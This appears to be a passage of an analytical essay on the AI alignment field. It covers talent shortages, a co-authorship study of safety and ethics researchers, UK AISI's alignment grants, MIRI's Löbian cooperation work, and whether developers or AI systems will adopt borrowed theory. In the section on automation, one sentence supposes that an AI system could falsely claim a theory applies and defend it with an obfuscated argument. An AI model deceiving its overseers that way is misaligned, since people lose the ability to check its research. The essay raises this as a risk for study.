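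| Employer | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | iterators | amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | iterators | machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | amplifiers | iterators |
| Independent research | iterators | connectors |

Few organisations wanted connectors, although most would have considered one with a strong record. Small organisations had usually formed around one connector's idea and needed people to carry it out. Funders preferred proposals on established research directions to proposals on many new ones. University researchers valued connectors more, especially those who could relate today's language models to older work on AI. In a comment below the report, one of its writers recalled that many interviewees had wanted something like 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers and one or two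 connectors. On those figures, connectors would be 2 to 3 per cent of new staff.

At the same time, many aspiring connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes. The report concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced connectors. It added in a footnote that there were few openings for theoretical work not tied to current AI methods, a category that includes much of agent foundations.

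A reader reasonably objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Employers can report a shortage only of skills they already know how to use. In 1930, a telephone company would probably have asked for more experienced relay designers, because its managers had no reason to know that an algebra could make design easier to teach. Even one or two connectors in sixty may not be a small demand if each creates work for the other fifty-eight.

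Connectors also differ somewhat from translators. According to the report, it is nearly impossible to hire connectors from outside, because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a long time doing it. A translator's advantage comes from long experience in another field.

MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. According to MATS, the main shortage was now of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each could take on only a few people before the quality of supervision fell, so even organisations with money still turned away promising juniors and hired people who needed little help. Even an expert newcomer from another science needs such help at first.

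Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over routine experiments. This does not clearly reverse the 2024 result, because the definition of a connector had changed. The term now meant someone who creates entirely new research paradigms, which is a rarer skill than linking experiments with theory. The interviewer, John Teichman, acknowledged that he had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up.

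### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

Studies of who works with whom do not have to rely on employers' opinions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. In their account, safety centres on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks, while ethics deals more with present harms such as discrimination. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then narrowed these to 6,442 using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, followed by a check by a language model.

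They labelled an author "safety" or "ethics" if all the matching terms in the author's papers came from one list, and "mixed" otherwise. They kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and looked at who had written together. Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one group.

This percentage appears to leave out every link that involves a mixed author. For safety authors, 73.5 per cent of links stay inside the group, and for ethics authors 68.2 per cent do. If there are 100 links among safety authors, these figures imply 36 between the groups and 77 among ethics authors. The overall share inside a group is then

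(100 + 77) / (100 + 36 + 77) = 83.1%

The published total thus comes from safety and ethics authors alone. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 per cent, are mixed, and they are the most likely to connect the groups. Some may be labelled mixed because of a single stray term, so they can't all be counted as translators. The division between the remaining authors is still real, since random pairing would put only about half of their links inside a group.

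Roytburg and Miller also claimed that the connection depends on very few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety author to each ethics author, then counted how many of these chains pass through the best-connected authors.

| Network | Chains through the top 1% of authors | Chains through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| With the safety and ethics labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
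| With the links rewired at random | 38.3% | 77.0% |

The 88.1 per cent sounds dramatic, but the figure is almost as high when the labels are assigned at random. A few prolific authors connect nearly everyone in this network to everyone else, whatever their subject. The concentration therefore reveals little about the border between safety and ethics. (The abstract attributes it to 5 per cent of papers, whereas the table counts authors.)

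A less prominent result is better evidence of a gap. Co-authorship links connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled.

The labels are open to dispute. Silva (2026), working with Serena Oduro, rechecked 4,317 of these papers for *Whose Safety?* and found that only 27.3 per cent of those labelled "safety" met a narrower definition. In a separate set of 69,290 conference papers, 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, and only 11 per cent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Silva argues that the usual definition of safety excludes racial harm from the start. If so, the two groups disagree about which harms matter, and a translator would not settle that disagreement.

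Joint papers are an imperfect sign of translation. Shannon wrote his 1938 paper alone, so a study of co-authorship would not have counted it as a link between logicians and relay engineers.

### Bringing in people from other fields

Several programmes now recruit researchers from outside the field. Principles of Intelligence, formerly called PIBBSS, pairs roughly 20 fellows a year with alignment researchers for three months, and supports some established scientists for longer. The work on belief states came partly out of such programmes. Adam Shai was a PIBBSS affiliate when he announced the first results, and Paul Riechers was a MATS scholar for part of the project. Their success shows that a few months of support can be enough to start a transfer, though one case doesn't establish how well a programme works on average.

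The largest recent effort is the Alignment Project, a fund led by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly one application in thirteen. Funding totals £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, an average of about £450,000 per project.

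Two of the projects show what the fund means by other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. Among other things, they ask what a designer gains by making a system remember some things and forget others, an option economists don't have when they study people. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that borrows from physics. Ordinary training can end at any of many solutions, and it is hard to predict which. Their method should reach each solution with a known probability, which might let developers steer training away from bad ones.

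UK AISI also changed how it presents the problem. *Our priority research areas* divides alignment into lists of questions for different disciplines and advises readers to go straight to their own. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* includes cryptography, computational complexity and game theory, and says it favours areas that the safety community underrates. This reverses the usual direction of translation. Relay designers never restated their problems for the mathematicians at Bell Labs, but here someone who knows alignment restates its problems in a specialist's language, so the specialist no longer has to discover that a problem exists.

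The amounts are large for this field. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025), an article on the news site Transformer, estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Open Philanthropy was then the largest charitable funder of such work and also Transformer's main funder. At the exchange rate Transformer used, AISI's £27 million is about $36 million, though many of its grants will last longer than a year. ARIA, another British agency, had already committed £59 million to a single programme, Safeguarded AI.

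The fund may not continue at this pace. When AISI announced the grants in February 2026, it promised another round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

There is no obvious shortage of people willing to move into alignment research. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field, and concludes that the field's calls for outsiders have worked and that "the talent is arriving". Most of the 18 had come forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so they were unusually keen. Still, the interviews and AISI's 800 applications together suggest that places and supervisors are scarcer than candidates.

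### Whether there is a finished theory to translate

Agent foundations may have too little finished theory for a translator to work with. One of its clearest results began with an idea from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Muehlhauser listed it in 2013 as philosophy that had mostly become mathematics. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Hofstadter argued that two equally rational players should cooperate because they will reach the same decision.

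To make this precise, researchers replaced the players with computer programs that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz had studied a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two identical copies cooperate, but one extra space in either copy's code stops them from cooperating. Patrick LaVictoire and others at MIRI's workshops used a more robust program, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

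Two such programs can cooperate, although each seems to have to wait for the other. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P has a proof, each program finds it and cooperates, so P is true. The programs' own system of logic can prove this step. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. So P has a proof, and both programs cooperate if they search long enough to find it.

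This mathematics is finished, but it has no obvious counterpart in a language model. Boole's algebra fit relay circuits because a relay contact, like a letter in the algebra, has two states. A language model does not choose its words by searching for proofs, and nobody can read its billions of parameters in the way the theorem requires one program to read another. A translator would first have to find something in a neural network that serves as a proof, which would be new research.

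MIRI itself moved away from this kind of work. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published a new strategy that listed policy first, public communication second and research third. The policy work aimed for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people. MIRI had become more doubtful that technical alignment research would succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. Later that year it parted ways with its agent foundations team.

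Bourgon's argument was about time, so it doesn't show that the theory is impossible or that more people would have failed to finish it. MIRI also thinks disaster could arrive sooner than many other researchers do. But if the institute that knew the subject best expected useful results to come too late, a shortage of people to apply them probably doesn't explain the lack of applications.

This diagnosis fits agent foundations much better than it fits singular learning theory or computational mechanics, which were well developed before anyone applied them to modern AI.

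### Whether developers have a reason to use one

A theory can be finished and translated and still go unused because developers gain too little from it. In the 2024 interviews, safety teams at large AI companies had a long backlog of experiments they wanted to run and questions they hadn't yet turned into experiments. A new theory would have to wait behind these. In response to the report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, said the team's most important vacancy was for managers. He added that one of the team's recent papers would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers.

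According to the later interviews, another barrier is that safety research and production are separate jobs inside the companies. A researcher can show that a method reduces harmful answers, but the engineer who puts it into a product must also make sure that the model still follows instructions, writes good code and gets its facts right. Companies mostly fill the production jobs from their own engineering staff, and according to MATS, outsiders can't study the work at all.

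The companies may therefore need a different kind of translator, one who can turn a research result into a lasting change to a product. Fellowships for physicists and economists don't train people to do this. Hubinger's move to Anthropic is a better example of what the work requires.

Relay designers had a commercial reason to adopt Shannon's algebra, because it saved contacts. The benefits of a safer model are harder to measure, and some go to people who never paid for it. Developers would be more likely to adopt a theory that also made training cheaper or more predictable, and that possibility may be the most promising feature of the Stanford project.

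### Whether AI systems will do the translating

AI systems may make the question less important by taking over part of the work. Some teams told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that they were moving toward AI agents that build whole features by themselves. They expected to need, within two to five years, fewer juniors for routine technical work.

Automated coding immediately made experienced engineers more valuable. They noticed when a program written by AI was badly designed and told the system how to fix it. Junior engineers more often accepted the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later. If research goes the same way, a translator who can judge whether a borrowed theory fits will gain from automation, because AI agents can run experiments that would otherwise require a team.

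Alternatively, the systems might find and adapt the theories themselves. They have already found forgotten results in mathematics, as with the Erdős problems. But research is much easier to automate when a program can score each attempt, for example by measuring a network's accuracy on a fixed test, because the system can then try a thousand variations and keep the best. A system choosing a theory from another field has no such score at the start.

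People may also be unable to check automated alignment research. A system that wrongly claims a theory applies could defend the claim with an obfuscated argument, the same problem that arose in debate. Until people can reliably check such work, automation would move the shortage from people who can produce translations to people who can judge them.

### What would tell the explanations apart

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

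| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Too few translators | Developers soon use a suitable theory once someone who knows both fields restates it | Two theories had translators by 2024, with no reported use in deployed models |
| No finished theory | Newcomers find little they can apply without first doing new mathematics | True of much of agent foundations, but less so of theories from outside |
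| No reason or time to adopt | Tools that work stay unused until a law, an accident or a cost saving changes the incentive | Companies report a backlog of experiments and a separate production track |
| AI takes over the work | AI systems propose transfers that independent experts confirm, with little human guidance | They find existing results well, but there is little evidence on distant fields |

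The first row is weak evidence against a simple shortage of translators. Two or three years is short compared with the 13 to 20 years engineers took to make Shannon's algebra routine, and both theories still have technical gaps.

AISI could collect better evidence by following up the 101 proposals it shortlisted, of which it funded 60 and rejected 41. After five years, it could count how many projects in each group had produced a method that other teams use. If the funded projects did no better, money for outsiders was probably not what the field lacked. The comparison would be rough, because AISI chose the proposals it thought strongest and some of the others will have found money elsewhere. The groups are also small. If 12 of the 60 funded projects and 4 of the 41 rejected ones succeeded, the funded group's success rate would be about twice as high, but chance could easily produce that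 difference.

Developers could provide a more direct test by publishing a list of the measurements and guarantees they want but can't get, in enough detail for an outsider to recognise a problem from another field. If specialists soon matched many entries with known results, that would show the field had lacked translators. If they found few matches, that would show the theory doesn't exist yet. If they found matches but developers didn't use them, the obstacle would be inside the companies. AISI's lists of questions are the closest so far to such a list, but a government institute wrote them, and the people who train the models may want something else.
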